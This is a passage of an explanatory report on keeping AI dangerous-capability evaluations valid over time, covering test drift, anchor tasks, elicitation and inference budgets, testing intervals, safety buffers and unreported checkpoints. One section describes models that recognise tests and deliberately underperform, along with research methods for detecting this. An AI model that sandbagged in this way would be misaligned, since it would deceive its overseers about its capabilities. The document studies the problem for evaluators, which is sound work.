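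METR found that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But Costa compared seven models that had both estimates and found that the new version spread them further apart. If one model's horizon was four times another's on the old version, Costa's line predicts a ratio of about 5.3 on the new one. If that is right, no single correction can convert old results into new ones. However, seven models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the line's slope runs from barely above one to 1.39. A slope of one would mean a simple shift, with the same correction for every model. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 31 models with both estimates.

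### When the old checkpoint is gone

If the developer has deleted K1, or an outside tester has lost access to it, the tester has to link the old results to the new ones through tasks or other models that were included in both tests.

#### Shared tasks

Anchor tasks appear in both versions of a test. Suppose the developer has replaced most of its cyber tasks but kept 20. It uses results from many models to estimate how hard each task is, separately for January and September. The two scales have different zero points, so the developer converts between them with the anchors:

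capability on January's scale = capability on September's scale + average of (b in January − b in September)

Here b is the difficulty of an anchor task, as in the formula from the first section. Suppose K1 was at −0.8 in January, which means a 31% success rate on tasks of difficulty zero. K2 is at −1.0 on September's scale, and the anchors' difficulty is on average 0.3 higher on January's scale than on September's. Adding 0.3 puts K2 at −0.7 on January's scale, which means a 33% success rate on the same tasks.

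This works only if the anchors are as hard as they were in January. If five of the 20 have leaked into training data and now look two units easier, the correction grows from 0.3 to 0.8. K2 then appears to be at −0.2, a success rate of 45%, and the rise appears to be 14 percentage points instead of two.

An anchor can drift even if it hasn't leaked. Kolen describes a science question about acid rain that became easier, presumably because the subject had been in the news. A question can also become harder as it dates, which would hide a rise in ability. In Florida, the share of third-grade pupils who passed the state reading test appeared to jump and then fall. Buros, a centre for research on testing, concluded that the anchor questions used in 2006 were the most likely cause.

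The assumption allows single anchors to drift, as long as the set as a whole does not. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) relies on this, and also drops anchors whose estimates are unstable. But drifts cancel out only if they go in different directions, and leaks nearly always make tasks easier. NCIEA (2021), an American organisation that advises states on school tests, says that the same questions used in a second year are not an equivalent test, because people have seen them. A developer should keep its anchors secret, check which ones have drifted most, and repeat the calculation without those.

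Anchors also can't separate better elicitation from a better model. If K1 did the 20 tasks with the old tools and K2 did them with the new ones, either could still explain a higher score. K2 has to do the anchors under the old setup, which gives the developer the two-point change but not the nine-point one.

#### Shared models

The other way is to give the new test to models that took the old one and are still available. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way to put separate sets of questions on one scale. If the other models' scores rise 11 points under the new setup, the developer can guess that K1's would have too.

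This assumes that K1 would have responded to the new setup as the reference models did, but models can respond very differently. In *Beyond Success Rate*, lifting a limit of $0.80 per task added 18.8 points to the score of Claude Opus 4.8, 10.3 to that of DeepSeek v4 Flash and 2.6 to that of GPT-5.5. If the reference models gained between 5 and 17 points, K1's missing score could be from 36% to 48%, and K2's improvement from 3 to 15 points. Other checkpoints from K1's own training run would probably be a better guide than other companies' models.

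*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds a common scale from average scores because results for individual questions are missing for many benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the scale. Such a scale is useful for following progress over years but too coarse for a five-point margin. If a developer has neither K1 nor a convincing link, it has no baseline, so it should run a full evaluation.

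### When better elicitation overturns an old result

In the example's baseline re-run, K1 scores 42% under the new setup, even though its weights haven't changed since January. That score is above the 40% limit that the January report set for later checkpoints.

The conclusion depends on why the score rose. If the developer only repaired broken tasks, K1 is as dangerous as it always was, and the developer needs to recalculate the limit for the repaired test. But if better tools let K1 carry out attacks that it failed at in January, and outsiders can build such tools, the January evaluation underestimated K1. Showing that K2 is no more capable than K1 would then not be reassuring, because the judgement about K1 was wrong.

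Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains. They looked at better prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning data. To compare them, they asked how much more training compute a model would need to do equally well without the improvement:

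compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would give the same performance without the improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute on the tasks they helped with, and some more than twentyfold. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They recommended a safety buffer to allow for improvements that nobody had found yet.

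By this measure, one good technique could take a model past the fourfold limit in Anthropic's old policy on some tasks, even without a new training run. This supports the policy's use of a separate time limit.

Much of the recent evidence concerns the inference budget, the computing power a model can use while it works on a task. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual:

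| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even the scores at that limit understate what the models could do.

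AISI had found something similar with Irregular, a security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10, which many attackers could afford. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgement about risk.

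Newer models also made better use of large budgets than older ones. If the developer tests K1 and K2 with the same small budget, the comparison may hide most of K2's improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range.

A fixed, modest setup is still useful for following a trend. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its measures of progress in hacking, because without it the best models succeed so often that the measure no longer works. But a developer that wants to know how dangerous K2 is needs the strongest setup it can manage.

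The most expensive setup is not always the strongest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that, after accounting for the extra cost, the model did considerably worse on cyber tests with its extended reasoning mode, Deep Think, than without it. Even with a lot of computing power, Deep Think's results did not suggest greater capability. Evaluators therefore have to try several setups and report which one they used for each test. Although the EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentioned special post-training, scaffolding and prompting without specifying which evaluations used them. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an old negative result is out of date.

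### Models that recognise tests or underperform

A test can also stop working because the model reacts to it differently. Suppose K2 could solve 51% of the tasks but recognises a third of them as tests and deliberately fails those. If the recognised tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, K2 will score 34%, and the developer will see almost no change since January. Re-running K1 on the same setup won't correct this, because K1 may not have recognised those tasks as tests, in which case the two scores measure different things.

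Models are getting better at recognising tests. In an AISI experiment included in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model was right 79% of the time when it had to tell evaluations from records of real use, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was less consistent on other such tests and stayed below the company's alert threshold. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model cannot tell when it is being tested, though neither result is evidence that a model held back on a capability test.

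Researchers mostly study underperformance in models they have told or trained to underperform. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments that added random noise to the weights of such models. The scores of models told to underperform rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, although one would normally expect noise to make a model worse. The noise apparently disrupted the underperformance more than the skill. In models trained to underperform unless they received a password, noise made no appreciable difference when they received it, as one would expect if they were no longer underperforming.

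*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adjusts selected internal parts of a model instead. This recovered more of the hidden capability than prompting methods alone, including in models trained to suppress it. Adjusting the same number of randomly chosen parts gave inconsistent results and often lowered the score, so the improvement probably depended on choosing the right parts.

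The researchers in these experiments knew what the models could do because they had hidden the skill themselves. K2's developer doesn't have that knowledge. If noise or fine-tuning fails to raise K2's score, the developer can't tell whether K2 has no hidden skill or the technique failed to reveal it.

These checks are more informative if the developer applies them to both checkpoints. Suppose a little fine-tuning raises K1 from 31% to 36% and K2 from 33% to 50%. The fine-tuning may have taught both models something about the tasks, but that would not easily explain why K2 gained 17 points and K1 only 5. K2 may have been underperforming, or it may have had a new skill that the old prompts didn't bring out. Either way, the original two-point difference was a poor measure of how much the model had changed.

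## What could have happened between two evaluation dates

Suppose the test setup stayed the same after all, and that 31% for K1 in January and 33% for K2 in September are accurate. The developer wants to write that the model never solved more than 40% of the cyber tasks, the limit in its January report. It has only May's 50-task test for the eight months in between, so it needs an assumption about how capability changes over time. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption:

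| Assumption about the months between | What follows from 31% and 33% |
|---|---|
| Capability never falls | The model never exceeded 33% |
| Capability grows at a steady rate | The model was at 32.5% in July |
| Capability rises or falls by at most three points a month | The model could have reached 44% |
| Capability moves gradually and at random, typically by three points a month | There is a 17% chance that the model exceeded 40% |
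| None | The model could have reached any level |

The monthly rates are invented, like the rest of the record. The first two assumptions lead to the answer the developer wants, but are the hardest to defend.

### Interval censoring

If a patient tests negative for an infection in January and positive in September, the doctor knows that the infection began between those dates but not when. Statisticians call this interval censoring. The same is true of a model that is below a capability threshold at one evaluation and above it at the next. It may have crossed the threshold the day after the first evaluation, so the developer should allow for the possibility that people could have used a dangerous model for almost the whole time between the two evaluations.

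If a model scores below a threshold on two evaluations, we can conclude that it stayed below the threshold in between only if its capability never falls. Similarly, a patient who tests negative twice could have been infected and recovered between the tests, if the test detects only current infections.

But models do lose skills, as the research on forgotten reasoning showed. Zvi mentions a more direct example in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), where METR tested an early version of an Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, sometimes fall between versions too. Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2 and the June version at 121.9, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the fall may not be real.

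Anthropic's current policy partly covers models that appear between reports. A Risk Report must discuss earlier decisions to use certain models inside the company. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This requirement would apply to a July checkpoint only if someone had examined the checkpoint closely enough to make that determination.

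### A limit on the rate of growth

Suppose the developer knows from earlier training runs that the score can't rise by more than r points a month or fall by more than f. The highest possible peak comes from rising as fast as possible, then falling as fast as possible to September's score:

peak = c₀ + r × (c₁ − c₀ + f × T) / (r + f)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the two scores and T is the number of months between them. If r and f are both three, the peak is 31 + 3 × (2 + 24)/6, or 44%, reached a little over four months after January. In July the model could have been at most at 39%, because it had only two months left to fall to 33%.

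May was therefore a good time for a test. If May's score of 30% were exact, the model could not have exceeded 37.5% at any point. But the test had only 50 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs up to 43%, so the model could have been above the limit even in May.

The September score limits how high the peak could have been only if skills disappear slowly. If one round of further training can remove a skill in a few days, the model's score could have kept rising until just before the September evaluation and reached 55%.

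#### Effective compute

Developers can apply the same reasoning to effective compute. Anthropic's policy uses ninefold yearly growth as its example of ordinary progress. If progress were twice as fast, the developer would make two years' progress in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. If g is the yearly growth factor, the time until a model is four times ahead of its baseline is

months = 12 × ln 4 / ln g

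| Growth per year | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 8 months | Time to a fourfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 1.7x | 3x | 4.3x | 7.6 months |
| 81x | 3x | 9x | 18.7x | 3.8 months |

Testing every six months is often enough at the slower rate, because the next test comes before the gap reaches fourfold. At the faster rate, the gap passes fourfold more than two months before the next test and reaches ninefold by the test date.

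If the rate of progress doubled and AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up, Anthropic would also treat that as a sign that a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. So a six-month schedule would become inadequate at about the time the model became dangerous in one of the ways the tests are meant to detect.

The rate may already be changing. Zvi cites METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic is about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would be, and possibly up to three times. If effective compute grew 1.9 times as fast, a fourfold gap would open in four months. But Anthropic points out in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, so four months is probably too short. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but Zvi disputes this.

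A cap on effective compute also leaves out some improvements. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so the measure would not have covered skills added after that stage, or better prompts and tools, which a developer can introduce in an afternoon.

### Gradual random movement

A strict cap has to allow for the worst case, but the developer may prefer to know how likely a hidden rise was. One simple model treats capability as moving at random in many tiny steps. If σ is the typical movement in one month, the typical movement in t months is σ√t rather than σt, because some of the ups and downs cancel out. σ is therefore measured in points per square-root month.

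If the scores at both dates are equal, the probability that the model rose by at least a points at some time in between is

P = exp(−2a² / (σ²T))

The formula above comes from flipping part of a path. If a path starts at zero, reaches a, and ends at zero, reversing every move after it first reaches a gives an equally likely path that ends at 2a. The chance that a path ending at zero reached a along the way is therefore the height of a bell curve at 2a divided by its height at zero. For a bell curve with variance σ²T, this ratio is exp(−(2a)²/(2σ²T)), which simplifies to the formula.

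If σ = 3 and the evaluations are eight months apart, the probability of a ten-point rise between them is exp(−200/72), or about 6%. If another evaluation at month four gives the same score, the probability is about 0.4% in each four-month gap and under 1% overall.

| σ | Chance of a hidden ten-point rise | With an equal score at month four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | almost zero |
| 3 | 6% | 0.8% |
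| 4 | 21% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 25% |

The result depends heavily on σ, which the developer has to estimate from earlier checkpoints. The estimate should exclude test noise. For example, if monthly scores typically change by four points and the standard error of each comparison is 2.6 points, the model's actual performance typically changes by about √(4² − 2.6²), or three points, per month.

K1 and K2 don't have equal scores, and the developer cares about a fixed limit L. The formula becomes

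P = exp(−2(L − c₀)(L − c₁) / (σ²T))

K1 was nine points below the 40% limit and K2 was seven points below it, so with σ = 3 the probability that the model exceeded the limit between the two evaluations is exp(−126/72), or 17%. Adding steady growth to the random movement doesn't change this probability, because September's score already reflects that growth.

The formula also works only in hindsight. In February, the developer had no score later than January's. If growth was random, with no upward trend, the chance of a ten-point rise at some time in the next eight months was about 24%. September's result can reduce that probability only after people have used the intermediate checkpoints.

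#### Measurement error and sudden jumps

All these probabilities assume that the scores are exact. An exact score of 30% in May would reduce the chance that the model exceeded 40% from 17% to under 3%. But a 50-task test has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the chance falls only to about 12%. A 200-task test with the same score would have reduced it to about 6%. The January and September scores also have errors. If K2's true rate was 36%, about one standard error above its score, the chance without May's test would be 37% rather than 17%.

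Sudden jumps are a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that the model passes through every level on the way up and down. A new post-training method might add 15 points in a week, and the developer might abandon it a month later. A small σ estimated from months with little change doesn't measure the chance of such a jump. If a one-month surge was equally likely to begin at any time in the first seven months, a test at month four would have only a one in seven chance of catching it.

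### Small updates in one direction

Random changes partly cancel out, so five changes of about three points each typically produce a net change of 6.7 points. But developers train models to improve them, so successive updates can keep moving scores in the same direction. In the earlier example, each of the five three-point updates stayed within the five-point margin when compared with the previous version, but together they raised the score 15 points above K1's. The score reached 40% after the third update and exceeded it after the fourth.

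A developer could try to prevent this by setting a stricter margin for each update. To limit the total to five points over five updates, the margin would have to be one point. Even if an update made no difference, the developer would need about 8,700 tasks for an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test, compared with 350 for a five-point margin. Comparing every version with K1 needs far fewer tasks because the margin can stay at five points.

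Zvi describes Anthropic's recent biology results as a series of modest improvements. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 8.4 working days to reproduce the work participants did with Claude Opus 5.5, and 15 days for the work done with Claude Mythos 5.2. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, but wants to know what number would have counted as crossing it. Without that number, it is hard to tell how many more such improvements the company would accept.

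### How smooth progress has been

Relying on occasional tests is easier to justify if capabilities usually grow smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks that small models could hardly do and that larger ones suddenly could. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Skill at arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly when an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, but it grew smoothly with partial credit.

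Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. A developer that measures single steps would have more warning. But the attacker needs the whole attack to work, so the danger does jump even though the underlying skill grew gradually.

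That debate was mainly about larger and smaller models, but more recent work follows models over time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for other models was six points a year. A straight line fits the recent period well, which supports planning on steady growth.

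Individual models can score well above the trend. In June 2026, the 90% prediction interval for the next leading model extended about five points above it, equivalent to four months of progress. A new version of an existing model can also score much higher than the previous one. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April 2026, and the August version scored 155.2. At the leading models' pace, that six-point gain would take about five months, but it took less than four. The two scores' uncertainty intervals do not overlap.

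Anthropic included a similar trend analysis in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's later figures. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was one point above that trend, which was within the error bars, but Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

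To measure how much its progress had sped up, Anthropic also split its history at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the company made the split, according to *Overview*, a summary of the system card. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, not AI, but its size matters more than its cause for scheduling tests. If effective compute growth sped up by the same ratios, a fourfold gap would open in 1.8 to 4.1 months.

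A general index can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software weakness). A developer that scheduled its cyber evaluations according to general progress could have left too much time between them.

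#### Recognising a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to early data, checked how well the curve predicted later models' results, and repeated this with later cut-offs. For three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their trend was about two to three times as fast as that of other models.

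Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. Software can check answers automatically in both fields, so they are convenient for reinforcement learning. The researchers warn that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. This gives some reason to expect faster changes in hacking than in laboratory biology, though none of the four measures tests either directly.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers suggest that recent training hasn't focused on these conditions, but they also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A light test with similar restrictions could show steady progress while the model improved much faster in realistic use.

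Evaluators may also notice a change of pace too late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, using data that include a model from November 2025. A developer that evaluates every six months can't wait nineteen months to adjust its schedule. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single turning point, while real acceleration may be more continuous.

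The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, and that the jumps have become smaller. The smaller jumps are somewhat reassuring, but they are between rival companies' models, so they are weak evidence about how much capabilities change within one company's training run.

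### Setting the safety buffer and the test date together

The safety buffer has to last until the next full evaluation, so its size depends on when that evaluation is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds need such buffers because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

Consider a model that scores just below the alert threshold. The developer takes no action and continues training until the next test. If the model then exceeds the threshold, the developer still needs time to run a full evaluation and add safeguards. The buffer has to cover growth over the whole of that period, plus an allowance for error:

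safety buffer ≥ r × (months between tests + months to respond) + error allowance

Suppose experts think that a model solving 55% of the cyber tasks would be dangerous, and the alert threshold is 40%. The buffer is 15 points. Chance can easily make a 200-task score almost six points too low, so the developer allows six points for error, and it needs one month to respond. The longest safe gap between tests is then:

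| Fastest plausible rise (points a month) | If the last score was just under 40% | If the last score was 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.3 months | 3.5 months |

For a model just under the alert threshold, doubling the rate at which its score could rise from one to two points a month cuts the longest acceptable gap between evaluations by more than half, because the response still takes a month. The eight months between K1 and K2 were acceptable if the score could rise by at most two points a month, but too long if it could rise by three.

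The last column also shows why a fixed testing schedule is inefficient, since a model far below the dangerous level can safely go longer between tests than one close to it. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for this in a footnote, which let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training of a model just below a threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. The policy also required informal forecasts of how much the results would improve by the next full test with further training and better elicitation.

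If the developer measures the buffer in effective compute, growth multiplies instead of adding:

buffer factor ≥ g^((months between tests + months to respond) / 12)

Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would last 9.8 months at ninefold yearly growth, long enough for a six-month evaluation interval plus one month to respond. At 81-fold yearly growth it would last only 4.9 months, and covering the same seven months would take a 13-fold buffer.

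A larger buffer allows less frequent tests, but it also sets off more alerts. If scores could rise by two points a month, the developer of K1 would need a 20-point buffer and an alert threshold of 35% to test every six months. K2 is already at 33%, so a harmless update could trigger a full evaluation. Google could use the formula to calculate how far it would need to change its test dates or alert thresholds if progress sped up.

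Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for a real developer. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A reader who knows only that a company has a buffer can't tell whether the buffer is large enough for the company's evaluation schedule.

### When another test is worth its cost

The buffer protects against gradual growth. Against sudden jumps, the developer can only reduce the time before it notices. If it tests every Δ months and a jump is equally likely at any time, a perfect test will find the jump after Δ/2 months on average. Let c be the cost of a test, λ the chance of a dangerous jump each month, and h the expected harm for each month that the jump goes unnoticed. The average monthly cost is

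c/Δ + λ × h × Δ/2

This is lowest when

Δ = √(2c / (λh))

Suppose a light test costs $50,000, the chance of a jump in capabilities is 2% a month, and each month that a jump goes unnoticed does $5 million of expected harm. The developer should then test once a month. If it relied on full evaluations costing $1 million each, it should run one about every four and a half months. These figures are invented, but the best interval depends on their square roots, which makes it less sensitive to errors in them. For example, a developer that counted only a quarter of the harm would test half as often as it should.

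Detection also takes longer when a test can miss the jump. If each monthly test has a 40% chance of catching it, the average delay is two months, compared with half a month for a test that never misses. This assumes the results are independent, but prompts that fail to bring out a skill in June will probably fail in July as well.

Sudden jumps in capability are most likely when the developer finishes a post-training run or adds a new tool, so it can test at those times instead of at even intervals. Google already assesses checkpoints after post-training runs. Other evidence can help between tests. For automated research, Google may use information about how much it is accelerating its own work.

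If the developer has no such clues, it should put one extra test in the middle of the longest gap, where it is least certain of the model's score. With σ = 3 and exact scores at both ends of an eight-month gap, the uncertainty is 4.2 points in the middle and 2.8 points one month after the start.

In September, the developer of K2 could still run the same 200 tasks on the July checkpoint. This is worthwhile if anybody had access to that checkpoint, because a high score would be a reason to investigate what happened. The developer can do this only for checkpoints that it saved and can still find.

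## Training runs and model versions missing from the record

A reader who has only K2's published scores for January, May and September doesn't know that the developer also has a checkpoint from July, which it can go back and test. Developers save far more checkpoints than they publish results for, and some belong to training runs that outsiders never hear about. Even if every published score is accurate, the reader could be wrong to conclude that the company never had a model with dangerous hacking skills.

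### What the scores leave out

Suppose the developer saved 20 checkpoints between January and September. In June it copied one of them and trained the copy on software vulnerabilities for six weeks, after which the copy solved 52% of the cyber tasks. The copy was too slow to sell, so the developer abandoned that branch in August and continued the main line, which became K2. The claim that "the model" never solved more than 40% of the tasks is true of the checkpoints that led to K2, but it omits the copy, which the developer also had on its servers.

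An abandoned branch could still be used internally or stolen. The developer could also train a new model on the branch's answers later, which might raise the main line's score much faster than expected from its past growth.

A company may keep one model for its own research and sell another that is weaker or cheaper to run. The published score then describes the product, even though the internal model may have more access to the company's systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny often leads companies to fix visible problems in released models, but outsiders cannot see how internal models behave.

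The record may also leave out "helpful-only" versions, which have no safety training. Refusals can lower a published score, so that score is poor evidence of what an employee or a thief could do with the helpful-only version.

The developer may also release a different checkpoint from the one tested. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can change significantly during the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most tests. A shorter test leaves less time for such changes but gives evaluators less time to find anything. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If evaluators test an August checkpoint and the developer then trains it for another two weeks, their result applies to the resulting model, K2, only if the extra training made no material difference, which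 requires separate evidence.

### The chance of missing a checkpoint

If the tested checkpoints were a random sample, the chance of missing every dangerous one would be easy to calculate. Let N be the number of checkpoints, k the number that were more capable than the developer's claim allows, and n the number tested. If the test never fails to recognise such a checkpoint,

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

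where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 1 of 20 checkpoints was more capable and the developer tested 3 at random, the chance of missing it is 17/20, or 85%. If 2 of 20 were more capable, the developer would have to test 16 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. It would then miss both only if both were among the four untested checkpoints, and the chance of that is 4/20 × 3/19, or about 3%. With 15 tests the chance is 5.3%, slightly too high.

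| More capable checkpoints, out of 20 | Chance that three random tests miss them all | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 19 |
| 2 | 72% | 16 |
| 5 | 40% | 9 |
| 10 | 11% | 4 |

Three clean results are therefore weak evidence. If it was equally likely beforehand that there was no such checkpoint and that there was exactly one, these results raise the probability that there was none only from 50% to 54%. Even testing all 20 checkpoints could miss a single improved one. If each test had 70% power against a ten-point rise, as September's did, the chance of missing it would be 30%.

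A developer with more checkpoints doesn't always need to test many more of them. If 20 of 200 checkpoints were more capable, testing 27 at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one of the 200 was, the developer would need to test 190 for the same chance. The reader usually can't do this calculation, because they know neither how many checkpoints there were nor how many were more capable.

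#### Why the sample is seldom random

Developers mostly test the checkpoints they are thinking of releasing, and outside evaluators test what the developer gives them. If all three tests in the example are on the main line, the chance of missing the abandoned branch is 100%, and more tests on the main line won't reduce it.

Choosing checkpoints deliberately can also be better than sampling them at random. A developer could run quick benchmarks on all 20 checkpoints, then thoroughly test the three that score highest. This would probably catch a checkpoint that was better at everything, but it could miss one that was better only at hacking.

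METR selected models this way for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to internal models and confirmed that these were their most capable at the time. METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May. The assessment period had ended two months earlier, so an internal model could have been much more capable than the public ones when METR tested it.

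### Unreleased models in 2026

Later in 2026, developers credited unreleased models with major results in mathematics and cryptography. In the clearest case, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI used an internal model that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". It had been training this model since 28 August, launched the first agents on 1 September, and had the solution on 5 September. During those few days, a version with more training became available, and OpenAI moved the agents to it.

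At least two versions of the model therefore worked on the problem within about 88 hours, while training continued. A log with one entry a month could easily have included neither. The announcement mentions monitoring and isolation, but gives no dangerous-capability scores for either version.

Similarly, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an "unreleased research version of Claude" raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not specify how this version is related to the ones it sells.

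*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) credits an internal Claude model with an algorithm that refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science. One concerned how quickly a computer can tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other how quickly it can find the shortest routes in a network. The two researchers had tried related approaches without success, and they simplified and extended the model's algorithm after it was found.

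The November results are closer to a dangerous capability. Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the mathematical problems behind new encryption standards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the company said these models were unreleased. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack needs far more computation than earlier attacks against the current standards. Anthropic had shared the results with several of the cryptographers two weeks before publication.

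These cases are good evidence that important models existed outside the public record, but weaker evidence of how far ahead those models were. Only OpenAI's announcement directly compares an unreleased model with a released one, and long runs with many agents can achieve things that an ordinary test would not show. When OpenAI credited "an internal version of Astra" with ten mathematical results in August, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. The cases also do not establish that any of the models was above a danger threshold, or that the companies had not tested them privately.

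Missing models can also distort the trend that developers and readers use to decide how often to test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, somebody who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at the same rate. Adding the newer internal models makes this argument hard to defend, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% interval for the second figure is wide, running from 1.5 to 2.8.

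### Silent updates and Model Equality Testing

A model's name can stay the same in the record after the model itself has changed. A company that serves a model over the internet can fine-tune it, compress it or change the software around it without telling users. An earlier evaluation score may then come from weights that nobody can use any more.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such changes from the model's answers alone. The user gives the same prompts to a reference model and to the online service, and collects several answers from each. The reference can be a set of published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The test then compares the answers like this:

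1. For two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
2. Average this count over pairs of reference answers, over pairs of new answers, and over pairs with one of each.
3. Calculate D = average within the reference + average within the new answers − 2 × average between them.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times, and see how often chance alone produces a D this large.

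Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a new one match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If random shuffling produces a value that high less than 5% of the time, the test reports a difference. D estimates a distance that statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy.

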